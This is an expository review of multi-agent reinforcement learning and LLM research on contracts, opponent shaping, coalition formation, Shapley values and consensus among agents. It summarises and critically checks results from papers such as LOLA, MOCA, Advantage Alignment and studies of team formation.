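In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017), Foerster, Chen and colleagues trained pairs of independent learners on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each agent loses 1 point if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one cooperates, it loses 3 and the other loses nothing. Over 50 training runs, the agents averaged −1.98 points per round, almost exactly what they would get if both always defected.

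Early in training, each agent's moves are close to random and don't depend on what the other did before. Defecting then earns 1 point more per round than cooperating, so both learn to defect. After that, an agent that tries cooperating alone earns even less than it would by defecting. Independent learners usually stop cooperating before either has learned to respond to a defection.

### Making defection expensive

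A contract can remove the temptation. Suppose the agents in the earlier prisoner's dilemma (3 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, 5 and 0 if only one defects) sign a contract under which any defector pays 3 to the other. An agent's payoffs are now:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 0 + 3 = 3 |
| **Defect** | 5 − 3 = 2 | 1 − 3 + 3 = 1 |

Cooperating is now better whatever the other agent does. Both agents have a reason to sign, since they can expect 3 each with the contract and 1 each without it. If both then cooperate, nobody pays anything. The payment has to be more than the 2 an agent gains by defecting against a cooperator. With a payment of 1.5, a lone defector would still earn 3.5, more than the 3 it would get by cooperating.

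The contract works only if something enforces the penalty for defecting. In the experiments, the program that runs the game does this, so the agents have to learn which contracts to offer and accept, but not how to enforce them.

### Alliances as dilemmas

In Diplomacy, two players can gain by working together at the expense of the others. *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2020) shows that forming such an alliance can be a kind of prisoner's dilemma. The paper defines a social dilemma between two players using four payoffs: R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, S for cooperating alone and T for defecting alone. A social dilemma requires R > P and R > S, plus a reason to defect, which can be greed (T > R), fear (P > S) or both. An alliance dilemma is a social dilemma between two players of a larger zero-sum game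 when the other players keep their policies fixed.

To see how common these dilemmas are, Hughes and colleagues generated 1,000 random games with three players and two actions. They tried 11 fixed policies for one player and checked whether the other two then faced a dilemma. In 54% of the games, at least one policy produced a dilemma. This count is generous, because a single policy was enough for a game to be included.

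The Matching game is a simple example. Three players each pick A or B. If one player's choice differs from the other two, that player gets nothing and the others split a prize of 1 equally. If all three choose alike, each gets a third. Suppose one player always picks A. The other two could both pick B and get half each, but a player that picks B alone gets nothing. Picking A is never worse than picking B, because it yields a half if the potential ally picks B and a third if the ally picks A. The learners ended up picking A and getting a third each.

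In Odd One Out, a player wins the whole prize by choosing differently from the other two. Against a player that always picks A, two allies would do best by each picking A three quarters of the time, winning an average of 3/8 of the prize each. Two independent learners instead learned to always pick B, which gave the third player the whole prize.

### Contracts as extra actions

Hughes and colleagues then built a longer game called Gifting. Each of three players starts with five chips of their own colour. On each turn, a player must give one of these chips to another player or throw it away. Whoever has received the most chips at the end wins a prize of 1, and tied winners share it. Two players that exchange chips can get half the prize each, but either would do better by accepting the other's chips and giving none back. Independent learners soon threw away all their chips and got a third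 of the prize each.

When Hughes and colleagues replaced one player with a program that copied the first learner's behaviour, that learner began giving the program chips, and the two shared the prize. So the learner could take advantage of reciprocity when another player already practised it, but three independent learners didn't develop it.

The researchers next let agents offer contracts. At every step, each agent could name a partner, an action for the partner and an action for itself. If two agents submitted the same contract, the program blocked all their other actions, so they had to keep it. Each agent's neural network had one output for moves in the game and another for contract offers, and learned both from the game's rewards.

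When two agents could sign contracts and the third could not, the pair learned to exchange chips and left the third with nothing. When all three could sign, they competed for partners, threw away fewer chips and signed more contracts. Across 50 games, players that signed more contracts also tended to collect more chips. The prize was always 1, so contracts could change who got it but could not make the three players better off as a group. A pair gained from signing only by excluding the third player, much as in Diplomacy.

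Blocking actions is a heavy-handed way to enforce contracts, so Hughes and colleagues also tried penalties. An agent that failed to keep its promise within six steps lost 1 point, the value of the whole prize. But agents move at random at the start of training, so they break most of their contracts and learn never to sign one. The researchers therefore forced agents to propose a randomly chosen contract at least half the time when they were free to sign. The agents first signed agreements to throw chips away, then learned that agreements to exchange them brought higher rewards. They gave away fewer chips than under binding contracts, probably because they still broke some of their promises.

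### Paying another agent to help

An agent has no reason to sign a contract that only specifies actions unless those actions leave it better off. This rules out some useful agreements. In a game called Emergency Merge, cars lose 1 point for every step they spend on a road, and an ambulance behind them loses 100 points per step. Everyone's combined score is higher if the cars let the ambulance pass, but the cars gain nothing by waiting, so the ambulance has to give them points in return.

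Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, study contracts that allow such payments. One agent proposes a contract θ, and any of the others can veto it. If they all accept, agent i's reward in state s after joint action a becomes

$$R'_i(s,a) = R_i(s,a) + \theta_i(s,a), \qquad \sum_i \theta_i(s,a) = 0$$

The payments sum to zero because other agents pay whatever one agent receives. A contract can also include a payment on signing. Agents remain free to take any action, but the contract changes what each action earns them.

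Christoffersen and colleagues prove that, with a wide enough choice of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium maximizes the agents' total reward. In such an equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing its policy at any point in the game, so agents cannot rely on threats they would not carry out.

The prisoner's dilemma shows why the theorem holds. Without a contract, each agent earns 1. The proposer can offer the contract that makes a defector pay 3, and add a signing fee of 2 for itself. Both agents then cooperate, and the proposer gets 5 while the other gets 1, the same as it would without a contract. Because the proposer keeps all of the surplus, it does best by proposing the plan with the largest total.

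The result can therefore be efficient but very unfair. The Nash bargaining solution would give each agent 3. A designer could limit the payments to protect the weaker side, but this might rule out contracts that maximise the total.

The theorem also assumes that every agent sees the full state of the game, and that the contract can identify whoever departs from the plan, either from the agents' actions or from the resulting state. It also assumes that only one agent can propose contracts. If several can, one may choose a contract that raises the payoff it would get if another agent's proposal failed, and this may lower the agents' total payoff.

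The experiments used much simpler contracts than the theorem. Christoffersen and colleagues designed one type of contract for each game, in which the proposer chose a single number. In Cleanup, for example, agents eat apples that grow only if somebody removes waste from a river. The proposer chose the payment, between 0 and 0.2 points, for each piece of waste removed.

An agent can't tell whether a contract is worth proposing until the others know how to respond to it. The researchers' training method, MOCA, therefore uses randomly drawn contracts for the first nine tenths of training, so that agents learn to play under each. It then keeps their play fixed while training them to propose and accept contracts.

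Christoffersen and colleagues tested groups of 2, 4 and 8 agents in five games. In the prisoner's dilemma, contracts led to the best possible total reward for all three group sizes. In Cleanup, Emergency Merge and a game about overharvesting apples, MOCA almost always did at least as well as a single controller trained to choose every agent's actions. The exception was the harvest game with two agents, where separate training did best because the agents had so much space that they hardly got in each other's way. The single controller was a weak benchmark in some games, because the number of joint actions grows so quickly with the number of agents that it learned poorly.

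### Choosing whether to be bound

Payments require control over the agents' rewards, which may not be feasible in practice. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) instead lets agents commit to actions. At each step, every agent proposes an action for itself, then sees all the proposals and decides whether to commit. If they all commit, the program carries out the proposed actions. If any agent refuses, all are free to choose any action.

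Under these rules, an agent can safely commit to mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because the commitment binds it only if the other agent also commits. If the other agent proposes to defect, the first can refuse and defect as well. Mutual cooperation therefore becomes an equilibrium, although mutual defection remains one.

A proposal affects an agent's reward only if the others commit to it. Zhu and colleagues' training method therefore calculates how changing the proposal would change the others' probability of committing, which requires knowing or estimating their commitment policies. An optional term penalises proposals that would leave any agent worse off than acting independently. With this term, agents learn to take some account of each other's losses when they make proposals, rather than being purely self-interested, but they can still refuse any proposal.

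In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents learned to propose cooperation and commit to it almost every time. Without a joint commitment, they almost always defected. Training with estimated policies led to the same result, though less smoothly.

Commitments that last several steps can help where no single-step agreement would. In another game, if one agent acts selfishly while the other gives way, the selfish agent gets 2 points and the other loses 1. If both choose the same action, both get 0. No agreement about a single round benefits both, but if they take turns giving way, each averages half a point per round. Agents that could commit to several steps learned to take turns.

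Zhu and colleagues also tested MOCA on the prisoner's dilemma, where the agents ended up defecting on each other, although Christoffersen and colleagues had reported that MOCA reached the best possible total reward in that game. Zhu and colleagues attribute the failure to the lack of a suitable set of contracts and hand-written rules. If they are right, the comparison mainly shows how much MOCA depends on someone designing good contracts. Zhu and colleagues' own method avoids that work, but it has no payments, so it can't get the cars in Emergency Merge to wait.

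Large language models might write the contract terms themselves. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) introduces a bargaining benchmark to test this, with contracts ranging from formal to natural language. Models did poorly when the parties' situations were asymmetric, and Emergency Merge suggests that payments may be especially useful in such cases.

### Changing what the other agent learns

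Another approach needs no enforcer. If defecting now teaches the other agent to defect later, an agent that accounts for this has a selfish reason to cooperate. Researchers call this approach opponent shaping, and it began with Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), a method from Foerster and colleagues.

An independent learner adjusts its policy parameters θ₁ to raise its expected reward V₁ while treating the other agent's parameters θ₂ as fixed. A LOLA agent tries to raise the reward it would get after the other agent's next learning step:

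$$V_1\big(\theta_1,\; \theta_2 + \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_2} V_2(\theta_1,\theta_2)\big)$$

Here η is the size of that step, and the gradient points in the direction that most increases the other agent's reward V₂. Since this direction depends on θ₁, the LOLA agent can calculate how a change in its own policy would change what the other agent learns.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 per round, close to the −1 they would get by always cooperating. Foerster and colleagues classify 81% of these agents' policies as tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other agent's last move. They also classify 20.8% of independent learners' policies as tit-for-tat, but those learners averaged −1.98. A fifth of the pairs can't have been cooperating, because the average would then have been about −1.8.

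When a LOLA agent played an independent learner, it lost 1.28 per round and the independent learner lost 1.54. Both did better than two independent learners playing each other, so an agent has a selfish reason to adopt LOLA even if the other doesn't.

LOLA agents need to know the other agent's parameters, or estimate them from its behaviour. Foerster and colleagues compared these two approaches in a game where agents collect red and blue coins. An agent gets a point for any coin it takes, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. Agents with access to each other's parameters took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time. Agents that had to estimate the parameters took their own colour about 60% of the time, not much better than independent learners, which took coins regardless of colour.

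LOLA also assumes that the other agent is an ordinary independent learner, which is false when both use LOLA. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) traces LOLA's failures to this assumption, because each agent acts as if the other will adapt. *COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant" and notes that it can move agents away from a stable solution they have already reached.

### Rewarding concessions after good treatment

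Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, simplify opponent shaping so that agents don't have to simulate each other's learning steps. Their method uses advantages, which measure how much better an action turns out for an agent than its average result in the same situation. In ordinary reinforcement learning, agent 1's action at step t gets a credit equal to its own advantage A₁(t). Advantage Alignment changes this credit to

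$$A_1(t) + \beta\gamma\,A_2(t)\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A_1(k)$$

where A₂(t) is the other agent's advantage, γ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of the new term. The sum measures how well agent 1 has done so far, with more weight on recent steps.

Suppose βγ is 0.5, and a concession has an advantage of −1 for agent 1 and 3 for agent 2. If agent 1 has done well and the sum is 2, the credit is −1 + 0.5 × 3 × 2 = 2, so the concession becomes more likely. If the sum is −2, the credit is −4 and the concession becomes less likely. Agent 1 learns to help its partner when it has done well itself, and to stop when it hasn't. The formula assumes that the other agent acts to maximise its own reward and chooses actions with higher expected rewards more often.

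Duque and colleagues tested the method on a modified negotiation game. Each item is worth 5 to one agent and 1 to the other, and both agents know these values. They simultaneously claim between 0 and 5 of each item, and the program scales the claims down if they add up to more than 5. Suppose there are two items and each agent values a different one more. If both agents claim 5 of both items, they earn 3 each. If both claim 5 of the item they value more and only 1 of the other, they earn 4.33 each. If one agent claims 5 of both while its partner holds back in this way, the first earns 4.67 and the partner earns 2.67, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

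Independent learners claimed as much as possible of every item. Agents trained on the sum of both agents' rewards did well together, but independent learners exploited them. The Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with each other and resisted a partner that always claimed everything. However, the game has no private values, messages or refusals, and every round yields some reward. It tests whether agents learn to share when they meet repeatedly, but not whether they can find and accept a deal.

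*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) uses a game that is closer to ordinary negotiation. In Trust-and-Split, two language models divide coins over several rounds. Each gets a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. A coin is worth 10 to the agent with the winning hand and 1 to the other. The agents exchange messages before making their claims, and learn each other's hands afterwards. They do best over time if they tell the truth and let whoever values the coins more take all of them.

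After ordinary reinforcement learning, the models told the truth about their hands but still claimed every coin. They had the information to find the better deal but no reason to keep to it. Piche and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model with Advantage Alignment and tested it in this game and in another with public values and no messages. The table gives average points per round, in the order the agents are named.

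| Pair | Without messages | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy and greedy | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Advantage Alignment and itself | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Cooperator and greedy | 68.3, 141.7 | 17.5, 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment and greedy | 82.0, 86.5 | 26.2, 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment and cooperator | 134, 102.7 | 44.9, 37.1 |

Advantage Alignment greatly reduced what a greedy partner could take, although the trained agents also took advantage of partners that always cooperated. Training was unreliable, since two of eight runs ended in greedy behaviour. When Piche and colleagues tried the same settings on a model from another family, all three runs broke down.

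### What each approach requires

| Approach | Enforcer | What it must be possible to observe | Payments between agents | Access to the other's learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding contracts on actions | Blocks other actions | Contract offers | No | No |
| Contracts with penalties | Deducts reward for a breach | Whether an agent kept its promise | No | No |
| Formal contracts | Transfers reward | Who departed from the plan | Yes | No |
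| Voluntary commitment | Carries out the joint plan | Proposals and commitments | No | Commitment policies or estimates |
| LOLA | None | The other's past behaviour | No | Policy parameters or estimates |
| Advantage Alignment | None | The other's past behaviour | No | Advantages during training |

Reciprocity needs no enforcer, but it works only if agents meet repeatedly, whereas an enforced contract can secure cooperation even in a single round.

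Training with Advantage Alignment requires the other agent's advantages, so competing companies would have to share information about their agents' rewards to train them together. The finished policy doesn't need those advantages, so a company can instead train copies of its own agent against each other and then use the policy with outsiders. Piche and colleagues tested something similar by using ordinary reinforcement learning to train a new agent against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent. The new agent learned to cooperate, because that earned it the most reward. When it trained instead against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model from OpenAI, it learned to exploit that model.

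## What happens to agreement as the number of agents grows?

Most of the agents described so far bargained with one partner at a time. Two agents form a single pair, and either can block a deal. Ten agents can form 45 different pairs and 1,023 different teams of one to ten members. A larger group gives each agent more potential partners, but it also means more agents can block a deal that needs everyone's consent.

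### More partners and more refusals

Suppose one agent proposes a deal to all the others, and each accepts with independent probability 0.9. Among n agents, the probability that all the others accept at the first attempt is 0.9 to the power n − 1. If the first attempt fails, the agents may be able to try again, so the last two columns of the table give the chance of agreement within three attempts, and the chance of eventual agreement if each failed attempt has a one in ten chance of ending the talks for good.

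| Agents | Pairs | Possible teams | First attempt | Within three attempts | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.90 | 0.999 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 10 | 31 | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 45 | 1,023 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.86 |

Repeated attempts help the largest group most, but they take time. With no limit on attempts, ten agents would need an average of 2.6 attempts to agree, while two agents would need 1.1, so the larger group loses more if the reward shrinks with delay.

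If a task needs only three of the ten agents, the proposer has to persuade just two others, and its first offer passes with probability 0.81. It can choose among 36 pairs of partners, so it can easily replace an agent that holds out for better terms. In seven-player Diplomacy, where each contract needed only two signatures, the negotiators' advantage over silent players grew as more of the seven could negotiate.

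Majority rule has an even larger effect. If six votes out of ten are enough, including the proposer's own, the deal passes with probability 0.999. An unpopular proposal still usually fails. If each of the other nine agents accepts with probability 0.4, it passes with probability 0.27. However, six agents can also split the whole reward among themselves and leave the other four with nothing.

In practice, acceptances are unlikely to be independent, because a good proposal appeals to many agents. The acceptance probability of 0.9 would likely fall as a team grows, because a fixed reward leaves less for each member. Agents that learn can respond to both effects by changing whom they invite and what they offer.

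### Power in a weighted voting game

In *Negotiating Team Formation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bachrach, Everett and colleagues (2020) trained groups of five agents to form teams and divide a reward. Each agent has a weight, and a team succeeds if its members' weights add up to at least a fixed quota. Only the first team to agree on a division gets the reward. Game theorists call this a weighted voting game, because it also describes political parties that need a majority to form a government.

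An agent's voting weight is a poor guide to its bargaining power. In one of the study's examples, two parties each hold 49 of a parliament's 100 seats, and a third holds 2. A government needs 50 seats, so any two parties can form one, and the smallest party is as useful a partner as the others.

The Shapley value measures power by how often an agent completes a winning team. Imagine that the agents join one at a time in a random order. The agent whose arrival brings the total weight up to the quota is pivotal, and its Shapley value is the share of all possible orders in which it is pivotal. More generally, if v(C) is what a team C can earn, and S_π(i) is the set of agents that come before agent i in the order π, the value for n agents is

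$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\Big[v\big(S_\pi(i)\cup\{i\}\big) - v\big(S_\pi(i)\big)\Big]$$

In a voting game, v is 1 for a winning team and 0 for a losing one, so the bracketed term is 1 when agent i is pivotal and 0 otherwise.

Five agents with weights 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 can join a coalition in 120 different orders. If the quota is 15, the agent with weight 5 is pivotal only when the weights before it add up to between 10 and 14, which happens when the agents before it have weights 6 and 7, or 6 and 8. Each of these pairs can arrive in two orders, and so can the last two agents. That makes 8 orders out of 120, or 1/15.

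| Weight | Share of total weight | Orders in which pivotal | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.143 | 8 | 1/15 ≈ 0.067 |
| 6 | 0.171 | 18 | 3/20 = 0.150 |
| 7 | 0.200 | 28 | 7/30 ≈ 0.233 |
| 8 | 0.229 | 28 | 7/30 ≈ 0.233 |
| 9 | 0.257 | 38 | 19/60 ≈ 0.317 |

The agent with weight 5 cannot win with just one partner, so it has less than half the power its weight suggests. The agents with weights 7 and 8 have equal power because either can take the other's place in any winning team.

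Many researchers treat the Shapley value as a fair division because it is the only one that shares out the whole reward and meets three conditions. Agents that can replace each other get the same share. An agent that adds nothing to any team gets nothing. An agent's share of two games combined is the sum of its shares in each. In a voting game like this one, though, the division can be fair only on average over many negotiations, because each negotiation leaves some agents with nothing.

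### Learning to pick a team

Bachrach and colleagues tried two protocols. In each round of Propose-Accept, the program picks a random agent, which proposes a team that meets the quota and a division of the reward in whole units. If every other member of the team accepts, the negotiation ends. If anyone declines, there is a fixed probability that the negotiation ends and nobody gets anything. Otherwise, another round begins with a new random proposer.

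In Team Patches, agents move around a 15-by-15 grid with several coloured areas called patches. Each agent demands a number of units of the reward and can change its demand as it moves. Agents on the same patch agree when their combined weight meets the quota and their demands add up to no more than the reward. For example, if the reward is 7 units and the quota is 15, agents with weights 7 and 8 can agree if they demand 3 and 4 units. If no patch has an agreement after 100 steps, everyone gets zero.

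The quota was always 15, and the weights came from a normal distribution with a mean of 6, so a team usually needed three members. Each group of agents played 500,000 training games with 150 sets of weights, and the researchers then tested the group on weights it had not seen. Each agent learned independently what to offer and demand, using only its own rewards from these games, without human examples or rules about fairness.

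To judge how well the agents negotiated, Bachrach and colleagues wrote simple bots for Propose-Accept. One bot picks a winning team at random and offers each member a share in proportion to its weight. When another agent offers it its own proportional share, it accepts half the time, and it becomes more likely to accept as the offer improves. A second bot does the same but uses Shapley values instead of weights. The researchers put one bot in a group with four learning agents and compared its reward with that of a learning agent in the same position in a group of five learners.

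The weight-based bot averaged 0.178 of the reward and the Shapley-based bot 0.185. The published average for the learning agents, 0.203, is too high to be an average over all five positions, because five agents that share one reward average at most 0.2, and less if any negotiation fails. The averages may count some positions or sets of weights more than others. If the true figure is 0.2 and the bots' averages are correct, the learning agents would still have earned about 12% more than the weight-based bot and 8% more than the Shapley-based bot.

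The bots were fairly easy to beat. With the weights from the earlier example, the agent with weight 9 belongs to 14 winning teams, but 11 of them include a member they don't need. A bot that picks among these 14 teams at random usually asks for more acceptances than necessary and splits the reward among too many agents. It also rejects half of the offers that exactly match its own estimate of a fair share. Bachrach and colleagues acknowledge that a better bot might beat their agents, and claim only that the agents make sensible decisions without hand-written rules for each protocol.

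The four learners in a bot's group had also trained with that bot, so they could have learned to exploit it. In a further test, the learners trained with the weight-based bot and then faced the Shapley-based one. The Shapley-based bot's average rose only from 0.185 to 0.188, so its losses had little to do with learners having learned to exploit it specifically.

### Close to the Shapley value, but more equal

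Under both protocols, the agents' average rewards were close to their Shapley values on most of the 20 sets of weights that Bachrach and colleagues examined. When power was very unequal, strong agents still earned more than weak ones, but by less than the Shapley values predict.

The match with the Shapley value improved when the researchers used less varied weights and included games in which all agents had equal power. This is weak evidence that the agents had learned to follow it, because when all five agents have equal power, each has a Shapley value of 0.2, and five similar learners would average nearly 0.2 each under almost any way of bargaining.

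The mismatch may have arisen because the agents couldn't work out how strong their positions were. To test this, the researchers trained a small neural network on correct examples to predict Shapley values from the weights. Its predictions were accurate, even though it was smaller than the agents' own networks. The researchers then gave the Shapley values directly to the negotiating agents, and the mismatch remained. The cause must therefore be either the way the agents learned or the rules of the negotiation. Each agent was trying to maximise its own reward rather than get its fair share, while the other four kept changing their policies.

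The Shapley value also doesn't account for the protocol. Bachrach and colleagues calculated what rational agents would do in a version of Propose-Accept with a fixed number of rounds. The calculation starts with the last round, when a responder accepts a single unit because refusing would leave it with nothing. One round earlier, it accepts only an offer worth more than it expects to get in the last round, and so on back to the first round. In each round, the proposer picks the team that meets the quota and will accept the smallest total share.

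In their example, two heavy agents have weight 0.4 each, three light agents have weight 0.2 each, the quota is 1 and the reward is 20 units. In the last round, the proposer gives one unit to each of two partners and keeps 18. Every agent has a one in five chance of being the proposer, so a heavy agent expects 4.4 units and a light one 3.7. Their Shapley values are 6 and 2.7. Giving every agent the same chance to propose therefore helps the light agents, which may partly explain why the learners' rewards were more equal than predicted. Equal chances to propose can't explain the same pattern in Team Patches, which has no proposers.

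For a longer game, which they describe as having ten rounds, Bachrach and colleagues report shares of 0.315 for a heavy agent and 0.124 for a light one, close to the Shapley values of 0.300 and 0.133. But the result is sensitive to the number of rounds. Extending the same calculation by one round gives 0.205 and 0.197, almost an equal split. If heavy agents can expect a lot from the next round, they demand more to join a team now, so proposers replace them with light agents where they can. The close match in this example is partly luck, although the calculated shares correlated strongly with Shapley values over all the sets of weights in the study.

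An agent's starting location also affected its share of the reward. In a version of Team Patches with two patches, the researchers varied the heaviest agent's starting distance from the nearest patch between 0 and 10 squares. Its share was high when it started close by and fell sharply as it started further away, because the others had time to form a team without it.

All these games had five agents, so they show how learning agents choose partners but not how agreement changes as a group grows. The value of a deal is harder to calculate in larger groups. Ten agents can join a team in 3,628,800 orders, compared with 120 for five. *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (2026) tests methods for choosing agreements in games with ten players. A program can find the best plan exactly when each player can make one or two commitments, but not feasibly when each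 can make five. If each commitment is either made or not, there are about a million combinations with two commitments per player and about 10¹⁵ with five. Because the best possible result in the larger games is unknown, the benchmark compares results there with what happens without negotiation. Choosing whatever gave the highest immediate reward did best when good and bad effects were balanced, but other rules did better when one kind dominated.

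### Separating group size from skill and conflict

A larger group may do worse because of its size, because some members are much more capable than others, or because their interests conflict more. In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues varied these factors in more than 5,000 games with over 30 language models and up to ten agents. The agents divided items, bargained over treaties or decided which shared projects to fund.

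The clearest results were that more capable models increased the total value of the deals but also took more from weaker counterparts. The researchers measured capability by a model's rating on LMArena, a website where people compare the answers of two models. A weaker party can lose even when the total grows. For example, if a stronger opponent raises the total from 12 points to 14 but changes the split from 6–6 to 9–5, the weaker side loses a point. According to Zhang and colleagues, play shifts from fair to exploitative within the capability range of current leading models. Gaps in capability mattered less in treaty bargaining than in the other two games. Letting a model reason for longer before it acted did not reliably help it.

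The Princeton senior thesis *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026) reports that greater competition reduced the agents' total payoff in all three games. It also reports that when competition was high, results no longer improved steadily as models became more capable.

The evidence about the number of agents is weaker, because the thesis describes its experiments with more than two agents as preliminary. They suggest that capable models can keep their advantage in larger groups, and sometimes increase it, by forming coalitions or by steering the group to a focal point, an option that stands out enough for everyone to settle on it. If so, a weak agent can't count on a larger group to protect it from a strong one, even though it has more potential allies. These results are about who gains from agreement, and they don't show that larger groups agree less often.

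### When nobody cares what the group decides

Agents may fail to coordinate even when their interests don't conflict. Researchers can isolate this problem by giving agents a decision in which none of them has a stake. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, asked groups of 4, 8 or 16 language-model agents to agree on a whole number from 0 to 50. Each agent started with a random number. In every round, the agents proposed numbers, gave reasons, saw everyone else's proposals and voted on whether to stop. A run succeeded if at least two thirds voted to stop within 50 rounds and all the agents then held the same number, which had to be one of the starting numbers.

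The agents succeeded in only 41.6% of 600 runs. The success rate fell from 46.6% for groups of 4 to 33.3% for groups of 16. If the 46.6% rate came from three agents each accepting independently with the same probability, the rate for groups of 16, where fifteen must accept, would be only about 2%. But these agents could see where the majority was heading and had many rounds to join it.

The choice of model mattered more than group size. Agents based on Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of runs and those based on the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. The larger model's success rate was 75.4% when the instructions didn't mention malicious agents and 59.1% when they said that some agents might be malicious, although none were. Groups given this warning also took about twice as long to agree.

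Berdoz and colleagues then took groups of eight honest agents and added one to four saboteurs, which were instructed to prevent agreement. Even one saboteur greatly reduced the success rate. The groups mostly failed by running out of time before they settled on a result, and rarely by settling on an invalid one. With four saboteurs, stopping required votes from eight of the twelve agents, so if all four saboteurs voted to continue, every honest agent had to vote to stop. With one saboteur, six of nine votes were enough, so the group could stop even if two honest agents also voted to continue.

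Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that N agents can agree despite B saboteurs among them as long as N is at least 3B + 1, so a group of ten can tolerate three. This assumes that every agent can communicate with every other and that the honest agents follow a suitable fixed procedure. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) finds that prompted language models can fail even when the number of saboteurs is well within this limit. A simpler program that followed the right procedure would succeed in these cases, so the failures come from how the models behave.

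More capable models do better at easier agreement tasks. In *AgentsNet*, Grötschla, Müller and colleagues (2025) asked groups of 4, 8 and 16 agents to agree on either 0 or 1, with each agent exchanging messages only with its neighbours in a network. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed every time, while Llama 4 Scout agreed in 67% of cases. A much harder task required agents to form pairs so that nobody was in two pairs and no two neighbours were left unpaired. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 55% of these problems, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved 75%. The researchers also tested groups of up to 100 agents and report that performance across all tasks begins to fall as networks grow.

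The researchers in these three studies gave instructions to existing language models but did not train them to reach agreement with others in the task. Bachrach and colleagues' agents had practised 500,000 times with the same partners, so comparing their results with those of the three studies would confuse the effect of group size with the effect of training.

Large groups seem to do much worse when their members have competing interests. In *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026), groups of 36 language-model agents reached consensus in only 165 of 2,160 games, or 7.6%. In similar experiments, groups of people succeeded between 18% and 95% of the time, depending on the conditions. The agents' success varied widely across models and conditions. When all agents could communicate with one another and the network had a few highly connected members, two of the models,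 including the very small Qwen 2.5 3B, matched or outperformed people. Network size had little effect on which models and conditions led to consensus. Extending the games beyond 50 rounds would have had a negligible effect on how often agents agreed.

### Can a majority hold a large group together?

Adding agents can make agreement easier. Two easily swayed agents may keep swapping positions and never agree. In a larger group, a majority gives them a stable position to join, according to *Temperature and Persona Shape LLM Agent Consensus With Minimal Accuracy Gains* (2025), which describes a 2023 study. In that study, *Multi-Agent Consensus Seeking via Large Language Models*, agents had to agree on a number and mostly moved to the average of the group's positions. Averaging works for numbers but not for a choice between two incompatible plans.

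For choices between two options, physicists have a simple model of how majorities grow. Let m be the fraction of agents that favour the first option minus the fraction that favour the second. An agent that sees the others' opinions chooses the first option with probability

$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\tanh(\beta m) + 1\big]$$

where β measures how strongly the majority attracts it. If 60% favour the first option, m is 0.2. With β = 2, the next agent chooses the first option with probability 0.69, so the majority tends to grow, and it eventually reaches about 98%. With β = 0.5, the probability is 0.55 and the majority tends to shrink. The dividing line is β = 1.

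*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) reports that De Marzo, Castellano and García measured β for language models. For Llama-3-70B, β fell to 1 in groups of about 50 agents, so larger groups would not form a lasting majority. More capable models still reached consensus in the largest groups tested, of around 1,000. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* attributes the limit to perception, because a model that reads a long list of opinions pays less attention to each and so responds less to the majority. An agent that perceived the proportions perfectly would respond the same way in a group of 50 as in a group of 5,000. If this is right, showing the agents a count of opinions instead of a list might raise the limit.

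A majority can also disappear after it has formed. When agents exchange arguments as well as votes, they may find mistakes in their reasoning and change their answers. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) finds that such changes are frequent. A system that stops at the first majority may therefore act on one that would not have lasted another round, while a system that waits longer may never stop. This problem doesn't arise in Propose-Accept, because an accepted offer ends the game.

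### Working out who has agreed with whom

Many agents may act alike without having agreed to. To tell whether they agreed, an observer usually needs to know what they told each other and whether they had a reason to keep their word.

In *Dynamic Coalition Structure Detection in Natural Language-based Interactions*, Kulkarni, Liu and colleagues (2025) developed a method for detecting coalitions in Diplomacy. The game's seven players form 21 pairs, and each pair can discuss several plans in private. The method treats an agreement as a pair of orders, one for a unit of each player. A unit has 26 valid orders on average, so one pair of units allows about 676 possible agreements.

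The first stage looks for agreements in the players' messages. A program records which territories the two players mention. A language model from CICERO, Meta's Diplomacy program, then predicts the orders for the units involved, once without the latest conversation and once with it. If an order is much more likely with the conversation included, the players probably discussed it.

The second stage estimates whether they will follow through. For player i, the score of an agreement α with player j is

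$$w_i(\alpha) = V_i(\alpha)\, V^i_j(\alpha)$$

where V_i is the agreement's strategic value to player i and V^i_j is player i's estimate of the chance that player j will keep it. The method calculates the value with a network trained by reinforcement learning, much as the agents in Kramár and colleagues' study valued contracts. It considers only the messages between the two players, because neither can see what the other has promised to someone else. Multiplying the two players' scores gives the overall score.

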